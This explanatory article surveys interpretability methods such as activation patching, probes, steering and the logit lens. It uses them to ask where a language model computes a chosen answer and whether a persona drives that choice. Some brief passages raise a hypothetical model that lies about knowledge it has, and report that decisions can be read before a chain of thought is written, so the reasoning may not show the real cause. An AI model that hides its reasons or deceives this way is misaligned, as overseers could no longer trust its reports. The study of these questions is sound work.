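# Finding where a language model computes a chosen answer, and what this shows about personas

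## How a language model arrives at an answer, and when a persona can be said to choose it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models. They build a reply by picking a next piece according to the scores, adding it to the text and repeating. Often a single pick determines the answer, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice question or heads or tails in a simulated coin toss. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal computations produce such a pick. If they have access to the network, they can record the numbers inside it while it runs, change some of them, and run it again to see whether the answer changes.

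Chatbots speak in character, so we can also ask whose choice an answer was. The default character is a helpful AI assistant, but a user can ask for a pirate, a villain or a small child, and some answers will change. Others will not, perhaps because the parts of the network that produce them give the same result whichever character is speaking. It is hard to separate where a choice arises from whose choice it is, because the network also computes the character.

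### From a question to two scores

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether it would prefer to do activity (A) or activity (B). They started the model's reply with an opening bracket, then compared the scores it gave "A" and "B" as the next piece of text. They tested every pair of 64 activities in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. Suppose (A) is "be trusted with something important to someone" and (B) is "format data into tables and spreadsheets". Across all the pairs, the first activity earned an Elo rating (the system used to rank chess players) of 2465 and the second earned 1374, so we would expect the model to answer "A". What has to happen inside the network for "A" to score higher?

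A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the network looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, in a table learned in training. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer of the network adds something to it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the update in two steps, leaving out some rescaling: x′ = x + attention(x), and then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′). Because each step only adds, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything that every component contributed, though a later component can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its opposite.

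The attention step consists of many attention heads working in parallel. One half of a head computes how strongly the current position should draw on each earlier position, and the other half determines what information the head carries over. Information moves between positions only through these heads. The vector at the opening bracket initially contains nothing about spreadsheets, so any information it later holds about them was brought there by attention heads. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons responds to a particular pattern in the incoming vector by adding a particular vector of its own.

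After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the bracket by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For two candidates the total cancels, so the odds of A against B are e raised to the power (logit of A minus logit of B). A logit difference of zero means even odds, and a difference of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1. The logit difference is a convenient measure of a choice because it ignores the thousands of tokens that are not candidates. *For What Reason?* (2026), a study of how models encode causal connections, shows that this difference equals the dot product of the final vector with one fixed direction, so it measures how far the vector points along that direction.

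### Layer, position and component

Where a model chooses an answer can mean a depth (which layer), a position (which token) or a component (which head, neuron or direction). Describing the result of a well-known experiment on factual recall, which Zhang and colleagues use as their illustration, requires all three. Meng and colleagues (2022) gave a model a prompt about the Space Needle that was correctly completed by "Seattle". They added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" until the model lost the answer, then restored the original internal states one at a time to see which brought "Seattle" back. MLPs in early layers did so at the tokens of the landmark's name, and attention in later layers did so at the final token. Giving only the depth would be misleading here, because early layers matter at the name and much less at the end of the prompt.

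Components vary in size. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which a model has to remember which object is in which box. They traced the ability to 72 attention heads in four groups. Each group was tied to a particular token position, and a head was part of the mechanism only at that position. A direction, by contrast, is a pattern across the whole residual stream. Many heads and neurons can write to it, and it need not correspond to any single part of the network.

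Two methods can give different layers for what looks like the same thing. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a direction that tracks which of two tasks the model Gemma-3-27B will pick. A simple predictor identified the preference best at layer 32. Pushing the vectors along that direction changed the choice most at layer 23, and the effect was concentrated between layers 17 and 26. These results don't conflict, because the predictor used the vectors at the end of the prompt, while the pushing changed the vectors at the words of the tasks. Presumably the preference is still easy to identify at layer 32, after the model has mostly finished using it.

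### Reading a computation and interfering with it

Some methods observe a model's activations without changing them. The logit lens takes the vector at a middle layer and multiplies it by the output matrix, as though that layer were the last, to see which answer already scores highest. It needs no training, but its evidence is correlational. It can also miss information. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example in which the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of the model GPT-Neo-2.7B, while a version with a trained decoder did. An early layer where the logit lens finds nothing may hold its information in another format.

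A linear probe is a small predictor of the form w·x + b. Researchers train it on recorded vectors x to predict a quantity, such as the answer the model is about to give. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information in an easily readable form. This evidence is correlational, because a network can contain information that it never uses.

Other methods give causal evidence by changing the model's internal activations and measuring the effect on its answer. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy one internal activation from the first run into the second, and measure how far the logit difference moves toward the first run's answer. This tests whether the activation carries the information that distinguishes the two runs. In ablation, researchers set a component's output to zero, or to its average, to test whether the behaviour depends on that component.

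Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs. It also provides causal evidence, though a large multiple can put the network into states it would never reach without steering. Sofroniew and colleagues applied steering at the words for half the activities in their study. Steering with a direction for "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 Elo points on average, and steering with one for "hostile" lowered them by 303.

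Attribution divides the credit for an output among the components. The simplest kind, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls direct logit attribution, uses the fact that the final vector is a sum of what each head and layer added. Multiplying one component's addition by the output matrix gives its direct contribution to each logit, but leaves out its indirect effects through later components. Another kind multiplies the difference between two runs' activations by the gradient of the output to quickly estimate, for all places at once, what patching each place would do. An attribution graph maps such contributions among features, the more interpretable units that an auxiliary network extracts from the activations. These estimates of causal effects are reliable mainly for small changes, and Zhang and colleagues advise checking the important ones by intervening on the model.

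Zhang and colleagues call patching and ablation the gold standard and say they provide definitive evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, claim less for such methods. If a probe at some layer predicts whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable at that layer, but an earlier layer might encode some other concept that causes both the probe's reading and the refusal. If changing the layer changes the refusals, then the layer affects refusal for the prompts tested, but other mechanisms may also exist, and the effect may not hold for new kinds of prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the assumptions behind a patching result, including that the patch does not activate a normally dormant parallel route and that the score measures the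 property of interest.

The sparing view looks right, and the point about scores matters a good deal for choices, because a patch can raise the logit of "A" over "B" in two ways. The network may now favour the activity labelled A, or it may favour the letter A whichever activity it labels. Asking every pair in both orders, as Sofroniew and colleagues and Gilg and colleagues did, guards against confusing the two.

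### The network and the character

In pre-training, the first stage of training a chatbot, a network learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. The result is a base model. Predicting text takes more than grammar. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story sensibly, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know. Marks and colleagues use "persona" for any character that a model learns to simulate, including real people, fictional people and AI systems.

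A base model will act as a crude assistant if the text before it looks like a conversation with one. An early method put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. In post-training, developers use such conversations to adjust the network's weights, making helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful ones less probable. The result is a post-trained model, also called an instruction-tuned or chat model. The character whose lines it has learned to produce is called the Assistant. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from any stage, which lets researchers compare the model before and after a change.

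Conversations reach the network in a fixed layout, the chat template, in which special markers show where each speaker's turn starts and stops. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the template, the model continued it as if it were a line of text inside a programming notebook's file. The marker that closes a turn is called the end-of-turn token. Researchers often examine the residual stream at the end-of-turn token of the user's message, because by then it can draw on the whole request. If a probe can predict the choice at that token, the relevant information was present before the model began its reply.

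According to the persona selection model, pre-training teaches the network many characters, and post-training selects one of them and refines it. Formally, the network holds a probability distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude or manipulative. Each training example acts as evidence, shifting weight toward versions of the Assistant that would have given the rewarded reply and away from those that would not. The result is still a distribution, which the text of a particular conversation narrows further. On this account, we can predict a chatbot's behavior by asking what the Assistant would do. The account allows for new skills that arise in post-training and for lapses out of character. The persona is not meant to explain everything, and how much it leaves unexplained is in dispute.

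### Testing for the persona

A choice is persona-driven here if it changes when the model's internal representation of its character changes and the task stays the same. A simple way to test this is to swap the character in the prompt. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compares characters that ran on the same build and differed only in their persona specifications. Tone and humour varied sharply, while factual correctness held. The completeness of factual answers also varied, because the persona affected which facts the agent included. A single reply can therefore be persona-driven in some respects but not others.

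Swapping the prompt changes the words as well as the character. An instruction to be evil might alter an answer because the network now represents an evil speaker, or because the word "evil" has some more superficial effect. A stricter test keeps the text the same and changes the network's representation of the character, either by steering it or by patching it in from a run under another persona. This test needs a control, such as a random direction of the same size, to show that not just any disturbance shifts the choice.

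A base-model process is a computation that is already present in the base model and works the same way whichever character is speaking. These two conditions need separate checks. Researchers check the first by comparing the base model with fine-tuned versions of it. Prakash and colleagues found 72 heads in the base model Llama-7B, then tested the same heads in Vicuna-7B, a version fine-tuned on user conversations. With every other head ablated, Vicuna kept 97% of its accuracy on the box task. When they kept random sets of 72 heads instead, accuracy was close to zero.

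Researchers can also copy activations from one checkpoint into another, a method called cross-checkpoint patching, to test whether the later model can still use what the earlier one computes. Whether a post-trained model inherits a particular computation from its base model has to be shown case by case. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, mapped where patching restored the truth of a statement in the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and the two maps correlated at 0.98 or above on all seven datasets. But the direction associated with refusing harmful requests differed between the versions.

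Comparing checkpoints is not enough to tell whether a persona is involved in a computation. If the persona selection model is roughly right, the base model already contains personas, so finding a computation there does not show that no character is involved in it. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes for emotional content did as well on base models as on their instruction-tuned versions. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that models trained on stories take on the habits of the characters they resemble, and that this also happens with personas that a few examples set up in a base model. The other check is therefore also needed, which varies the speaker and tests whether the computation stays the same. It is not enough by itself either, since post-training could create a mechanism that every persona then shares.

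A choice can be persona-driven even when a base-model process carries it out. To answer the question about trust and spreadsheets, the network presumably has to represent the two activities, favour one, find the letter attached to it and raise that letter's logit. A villain and the Assistant might differ only in which activity they favour, while the same attention heads, inherited from the base model, find the letter in both cases.

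Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on the Assistant's choices and applied it to activations recorded under an evil persona. The probe's predictions correlated with the evil persona's preferences at +0.24, even though those preferences correlated with the Assistant's at −0.15. Steering along the probe's direction also changed the evil persona's choices. This is evidence that characters share some machinery, though the correlation is modest. Because these were personas within post-trained models, the result leaves open whether the base model had that machinery first.

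Asking at which step the persona enters is more useful than asking whether the persona or the base model made the choice. To find that step with patching, researchers can give the model the same question under two personas that answer it differently, then copy activations from one run into the other, one layer and one position at a time. If copying the activations at the words for the activities is enough to transfer the villain's answer, the persona had already had its effect there. If only the activations at the final bracket transfer it, the persona probably came in later, when the network was putting the answer together. For this test to work, the persona instruction must come before the question, because attention heads draw only on earlier positions and the activations at the activities could not otherwise reflect the persona.

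Behaviour alone may not reveal how a model arrived at its answer. Marks and colleagues imagine a model post-trained to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could simulate Alice, who knows the results and lies about them, or it could switch, for that topic only, to simulating Bob, who answers honestly but whose knowledge stops in 2020. Both would give the same reply. A probe for the 2024 results might tell them apart, because it should succeed if the model is simulating Alice and could well fail if it is simulating Bob.

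## Choosing a letter in a multiple-choice question

Multiple-choice questions are useful for studying where a network makes a choice, because a single token gives the answer and researchers control which letter goes with which option. For example, they can ask the colour of corn in two prompts, listing "yellow" first in one and second in the other. The prompts contain the same words but should lead to different letters. Much of the evidence on where models choose a letter comes from copying activations between the two prompts in such pairs.

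### Copying an activation from one run into another

Activation patching needs a donor prompt, which supplies an activation, and a recipient prompt, which receives it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Researchers run the model on the donor prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the recipient prompt and overwrite the activation at one place, such as the residual stream at the last token after layer 10, with the saved one. Computation before that point is unchanged, and computation after it uses the donor's activation. The researchers compare the resulting logits with those of an unaltered recipient run, then repeat the experiment at other places.

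In a 32-layer model, a sweep over the layers at one token position takes 32 altered runs and produces a curve. Sweeping over positions as well produces a grid. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the whole residual stream, then narrowing to single MLPs and attention heads. Path patching, the most selective version, alters only what one component passes to one other component. It can show whether a head affects the answer directly or through other components.

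A patch can reveal only the parts of the network that behave differently on the two prompts. Suppose the recipient prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". If the donor prompt is "The Louvre is in", patching shows where the network represents the landmark and recalls its location. If the donor is an Italian version of the recipient prompt, patching shows where the network represents the language. Neither comparison reveals the parts that make a place name a likely completion. Similarly, reordering the options of a question reveals the parts that separate A from B, but not the parts that make the model answer with a letter. In cross-checkpoint patching, the donor and recipient runs also come from different models.

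The direction of copying also affects what a patch shows. In denoising, researchers copy an activation from a clean run, which shows the behaviour being studied, into a corrupted run, which does not. If the behaviour returns, the activation was sufficient to restore it. In noising, they copy from the corrupted run into the clean one, and if the behaviour disappears, the activation was necessary for it. When the two prompts are the same question with its options in a different order, neither is really corrupted, and a successful patch replaces one letter with the other.

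Some early studies corrupted a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that noise can disrupt the mechanism being studied as well as remove the information. They used a task in which a sentence mentions John and Mary, John gives something away, and the model must name Mary as the recipient. In GPT-2 small, the attention heads that copy the right name normally put 0.58 of their attention on it. When Zhang and Nanda swapped one name for the other, these heads worked as before with the roles reversed. When they added noise instead, the heads divided their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words wherever possible.

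### Measuring how far the answer moves

Let LD be the logit of the donor's answer minus the logit of the recipient's answer. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, express the effect of a patch as the share of the distance it covers between the two unaltered runs:

R = (LD patched − LD recipient) / (LD donor − LD recipient)

R is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it moves the logit difference all the way to the donor's value. Suppose the donor's answer is A and the recipient's is B, and the logit difference is −2 in the recipient run, +3 in the donor run and +1 after the patch. Then R = (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6. The answer flips from B to A because the difference changes from negative to positive, which would happen at any R above 0.4. If the donor's logit difference had been +10, a flip would have needed an R of only about 0.17, so counting flips and averaging R can give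 different impressions of the same layer.

Recovery can also be measured with probabilities, which are easier to understand. Counting only the two candidates, the probability of A in this example is 12% in the recipient run, 73% after the patch and 95% in the donor run, which gives a recovery of 0.73. But the logit difference is closer to how the network works, because what a component adds to the residual stream shifts the difference by a roughly fixed amount, while its effect on the probability depends on what else is in the stream. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that raising a logit by 2 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

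Probability can't fall below zero, so it can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that work against the right name in the John and Mary task. In Zhang and Nanda's main test with swapped names, the logit difference detected both heads, but probability missed one. The right name had an average probability of only 3% in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower that average by more than 3 percentage points. Accuracy is even worse for exploring a network, because it gives all the credit to whichever component happens to change the answer.

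The logit difference can mislead because it can rise when the recipient's answer gets worse, even if the donor's answer gets no better. In the example above, a patch that disrupted the computation and left A and B with equal logits would move the difference from −2 to 0, giving R = 0.4 without transferring any information. Checking the two logits separately guards against this. Thavarasa and Sukumar also count a flip only when the two candidate answers together keep at least 30% of the probability.

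### The layer of onset

Patching the last token at the last layer gives an R of 1 for any model and any pair of prompts. The network computes its logits from that vector alone, so copying it reproduces the donor's logits exactly. Before the first layer, the last token is usually the same in both prompts (a colon or an opening bracket, for example), so copying its vector changes nothing and R is 0. Because R usually has to rise from 0 to 1 across the layers, the useful result of a sweep at the last token is the layer where the rise starts, called the onset, rather than a high R in the final layers.

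The onset is the depth at which the decisive information reaches the last token, though the network may have computed that information earlier, at another token. Suppose researchers patch the last token after layer 10. The heads in layer 11 and above still read from the earlier tokens, whose vectors come from the recipient prompt. If the letter has not reached the last token by then, those heads will copy over the recipient's letter, and the patch will have little effect. The patch will succeed if the letter has already arrived and nothing later replaces it.

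### Tracing facts and editing them

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the best-known early use of the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, where they called it causal tracing and applied it to facts, as in their Space Needle experiment. Across 1,000 factual statements, adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL gave to its original answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the name, brought back an average of 8.7 points. They also found strong effects in the last layers at the prompt's last token, which they called unsurprising.

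Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject. To test this, they changed the weights of one such MLP so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. Such edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the facts were stored.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts known to the model GPT-J and compared the strength of the tracing result at a layer with how well an edit at that layer worked. At layer 6, the usual layer for such edits, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing finds where information about a fact is present while the model runs, but an edit can evidently install a new association somewhere else.

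The original peak also depended on the method. Meng and colleagues had restored several neighbouring MLPs at once. Zhang and Nanda found that this typically produced a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. When they swapped names instead of adding noise, the peak was two to five times lower. These findings don't make the tracing result false, but they do mean that "the fact is stored at layer 15" is too strong a claim.

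### Heads that find the letter

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied these methods to multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They had good reason to suspect that knowing an answer and naming its letter are different skills. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 32% on a standard test when they compared the probabilities it gave to the full text of each option, but 26%, about the same as guessing, when they compared the probabilities it gave to the letters. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 65% by text and 68% by letter.

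Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. Lieberum and colleagues ranked its components by how much each directly raised the correct letter's logit above the average of the four letters. 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. Patching all 45 from a donor question into a recipient question recovered most of the model's accuracy on the donor's answer.

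Lieberum and colleagues called some of the 45 heads "correct letter" heads. At the final token, these heads attend to the label of the correct option, such as the C in "(C)", rather than to its text, and raise that letter's logit. Because the label comes before its text and information cannot flow backwards, the label's vector cannot contain information about whether that text is correct. The heads must get most of that information from elsewhere. The researchers traced it to "content gatherer" heads, which carry information from the text of the correct option to the final token. The main content gatherer is in layer 24, and the most influential correct letter head is in layer 40.

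A correct letter head matches the chosen option to its label partly by position in the list and partly by the particular letters A, B, C and D. Three dimensions of the head's internal space were enough to do this for the letters A to D, and they seemed to encode something like "the nth item in a list". With random capital letters as labels, the three dimensions recovered only between a third and a half of the loss, the usual measure of prediction error. With numbers as labels, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, and Chinchilla itself did badly.

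The prompts opened by stating that a highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI was answering the questions. Removing that sentence made no significant difference to the tests of the three-dimensional version, which is weak evidence that the letter-finding heads don't depend on how the prompt describes the speaker. But Lieberum and colleagues were testing the effect of formatting, and they did not try a speaker who would want to give a different answer.

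### Choosing the content and producing the symbol

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied the same skill in three smaller models that anyone can download: the instruction-tuned versions of Olmo (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion. They used two established tests, MMLU (exam questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), and a very easy test of their own called Colors. In a typical Colors question, the model is told that corn is yellow and must pick corn's colour from four options. All the models could name the colour every time when they were given no options, so a model that fails the multiple-choice version must be failing to connect the colour with its letter, a step called symbol binding.

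To rule out a bias toward the letter A, Wiegreffe and colleagues put the correct option in each of the four positions and repeated the questions with the labels Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4. They then patched the last token, one layer at a time, between versions of a question in which the correct answer had moved, for example from B to A. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, the answer changed at layer 24 for both Colors and HellaSwag, although the model did much worse on HellaSwag. Most of the effect at that layer came from a single attention head.

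With the logit lens, the largest rises in the correct letter's score appeared later, at layers 26 and 29. The network seems to take a few layers to turn the information that arrives at layer 24 into a high score for a particular token. The MLPs raised the scores of all four letters about equally, while attention accounted for the gap between the correct letter and the others. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 attention heads contributed noticeably.

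Unusual labels separated the steps further. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle layers first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which did not appear in the question. Q, Z, R and X abruptly took over at layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues also patched from a question labelled with letters into one labelled with numbers, keeping the correct option in the same place, and found that the important layer was 29 rather than 24. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the chosen option and layer 29 encodes the symbol at that position. This fits rather well with the content gatherers and correct letter heads in Chinchilla.

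All these patches were at the last token, so they show when the choice arrives there. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked at earlier tokens in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes on school science questions to predict which of the four options the model would choose. The probes succeeded in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, which comes before the word "Answer" in the prompt. At the tokens just before the reply, they succeeded only in the later layers.

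Wong and colleagues then tested whether the probes were detecting the winning option or its letter. They shuffled the letters, left the options in their original order and used the same probes without retraining. At the line break, the probes still identified the position of the winning option but not its new letter. Just before the reply, in the late layers, they identified the new letter almost perfectly but no longer identified the position. Patching along probe directions supported the same division. These models appear to choose an option as soon as they have read the list and determine its letter later.

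In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens, the trained version of the logit lens, to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. The permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D, rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the layers, and the models chose among them in the second half. The researchers then took the activations at the last token of a question about whether a text was positive or negative, and patched them into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they patched early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched late ones.

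The late patches succeeded trivially, as before, but the layer at which the output changed is informative, and it agreed with the tuned lens. The results probably only appear to conflict with those of Wong and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues looked at the token where the reply begins, and the letters can become likely there as a group before any attention head has copied over the choice the network made at an earlier token.

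The basic skill of choosing a letter probably doesn't come from assistant training. Gupta and colleagues found their two phases in models trained only to predict text. Wiegreffe and colleagues tracked the base version of Olmo during pre-training, and its accuracy on Colors rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 steps, long before any assistant training. They did not show that the same head is responsible in both the base and assistant versions of Olmo. None of these studies changed the character giving the answer, so although there is good evidence that the skill exists before assistant training, there is almost none that the process stays the same across characters.

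### Where an instruction takes effect

The letter a model gives can also depend on an instruction. In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) asked Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters for the first or last letter of a word. The two prompts differ only in the word "first" or "last", and for "moonlight" the answers are "m" and "t". Their other tasks were looking up a value in a short list and naming the person who had suggested going to a certain place.

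Replacing the vectors for "first" with those for "last" at a single layer usually changed the answer in the early layers, but hardly ever did after a certain layer. The researchers call this layer the onset of instruction following and locate it by fitting a single step to the curve of the patching effect across layers. Patching the final token had almost no effect before the onset and a growing effect after it. Patching words that were the same in both prompts never changed the answer. In tasks with two steps, such as looking up a value and then giving its first letter, the onset came at about the same depth.

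Pola and Balasubramanian interpret the onset as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out, but the evidence shows only that other tokens have already received the needed information from the keyword by the time patching it has no effect. Patching a keyword before the first layer amounts to changing the word in the prompt, so success there is as trivial as success at the final token in late layers. These patches don't show whether the network has started to carry out the instruction by the time the effect disappears.

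Thavarasa and Sukumar designed donors that separate an intermediate result from the final answer. The recipient prompt gave the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight worked examples and a new number above 5, so its answer was "dog". They patched the last token from three donors. The table gives the results for Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers.

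| Donor's rule | Is the donor's number above 5? | Donor's own answer | Recipient's answer after patching layer 22 | Recipient's answer after patching layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as recipient's | No | cat | cat | cat |
| Dog and cat swapped | Yes | cat | dog | cat |
| Dog and cat swapped | No | dog | cat | dog |

In the last row, the donor and the recipient would both have answered "dog", yet copying the donor's vector at layer 22 made the recipient answer "cat". At that layer the vector evidently carried the result of the test, "not above 5", and the recipient applied its own rule to that result. One layer later, the vector carried the answer word itself.

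Patching the number showed that Gemma-3-4B had computed the condition even earlier, around layers 14 and 15, and only later moved the result to the last token. The same order appeared in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B and in six languages, and the result met a standard fixed in advance in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language. The number of layers between the two stages varied, however. In Qwen3-8B, the condition was clearest at layer 23, and the answer word became dominant only at layer 30.

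This design would suit studying personas well. If a villain and the Assistant give different answers, they might be judging the situation differently or responding differently to the same judgment, and an ordinary patch that transfers the answer would not distinguish the two.

### Sufficient but not necessary

A component can restore an answer when researchers patch it, yet make no difference when they remove it. Suppose two heads each bring the chosen letter to the last token, and either one is enough. Copying either head's output from a donor run into the recipient run (denoising) can then change the recipient's answer, so this test finds both heads. Ablating one head in the donor run (noising) has no effect because the other still delivers the letter, so testing the heads one at a time misses both. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to an OR gate.

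Some heads act as backups and contribute fully only when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite earlier work in which backups made up for 70% of the loss. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 3 to the logit difference lowers the difference by only 0.9, so an experimenter who looked only at the ablation would seriously underestimate the head's normal role.

Conversely, a successful denoising patch may locate one late step in a computation and miss the rest. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds only to the two words together. The head is necessary, but restoring its output alone has no effect if the prompt no longer contains "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize" because that output already reflects the earlier steps.

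*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends combining several kinds of evidence. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement for the circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples. The textbook also recommends patching unrelated activations as a control. Where backup components exist, the behaviour may survive ablation even if the ablated component was active in the normal run.

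### When a patched direction misleads

Researchers often want to patch less than a whole vector. They choose a direction v, measure how far the donor's and the recipient's vectors extend along it, and change the recipient's vector only by the difference:

patched vector = recipient vector + (p donor − p recipient) × v

Here p is the length of each vector's projection onto v. Distributed alignment search trains v until patching along it changes the answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed even when the network does not normally use v to produce the answer.

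Patching along a direction v can mislead an experimenter when v combines two directions at right angles to each other. One is disconnected, meaning that it differs between the two prompts but has no effect on later computation. The other is dormant, meaning that it could change the answer but has the same value in both prompts. Patching either direction alone would not change the answer. Suppose the disconnected value is 4 in the donor and 0 in the recipient, the dormant value is 0 in both, and v points halfway between the two directions. Patching along v moves the recipient's vector by 2 along each direction. The dormant value is now 2 instead of 0, and the answer may change. The experimenter would think that v encodes the choice, when the patch has activated a pathway that neither run used.

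Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in the John and Mary task. Patching a learned direction inside one MLP appeared to change the model's information about the order of the names, although that MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that this is especially likely inside an MLP, because many directions there have no effect on the MLP's output, and that patching the residual stream is safer. They also showed that editing a fact in an MLP's weights is roughly equivalent to patching one direction. So an edit can work through a dormant route at a layer that never stored the fact, which would explain what Hase and colleagues had found.

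Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that seem perfectly good, and they attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Even if Wu and colleagues are right about the definition, a successful patch on the kind of example used in training is weak evidence that a direction has a general role.

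Thavarasa and Sukumar trained a direction to switch the answer between "dog" and "cat", but it was tied to those two words rather than to the general operation of choosing an answer according to a rule. On new questions with those words, it worked every time in all three models. When they used the same rule with "fox" and "owl", it worked in at most 1.3% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, they also kept "dog" and "cat" but translated the rest of the prompt into Tamil or Chinese, and the direction worked at least 97% of the time.

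## Choices detectable before the written reasoning

In the experiments so far, the model gave its answer as the next token. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens, and each token becomes part of the model's input for the tokens that follow. We can therefore ask at which token a choice arises, as well as at which layer. The model might compute an answer by the end of the prompt and then write an argument for it, or it might have no answer until the argument produces one. If the choice comes first, someone who reads the chain of thought to learn why the model made it may not find the real reason there.

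### The decision to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a model's choice of whether to call a tool. A tool is an outside program, such as a weather service, that a model operates by writing a command in a fixed format. They tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on cases from the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks. Each case contained a user's request and a list of tools, and sometimes none of the tools suited the request.

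The researchers recorded the residual stream just before the first reasoning token, at several points during the reasoning, and at its end. At each position they trained a linear probe to predict whether the model would call a tool. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Before the model had written any reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth.

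The score dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and rose almost to 1 by the end. The prediction made before the reasoning matched the one made at the end more than 80% of the time. The reasoning may have changed the decision in up to a fifth of cases, though some of the mismatches are presumably probe errors.

To test whether this signal affects the decision, they averaged the pre-reasoning activations of cases that ended in a tool call and subtracted the average for the other cases. According to their summary, steering with this direction flipped 7 to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives the flip rates at the strongest setting, each based on 100 cases.

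| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls that steering prevented | Tool calls that steering produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions at all.

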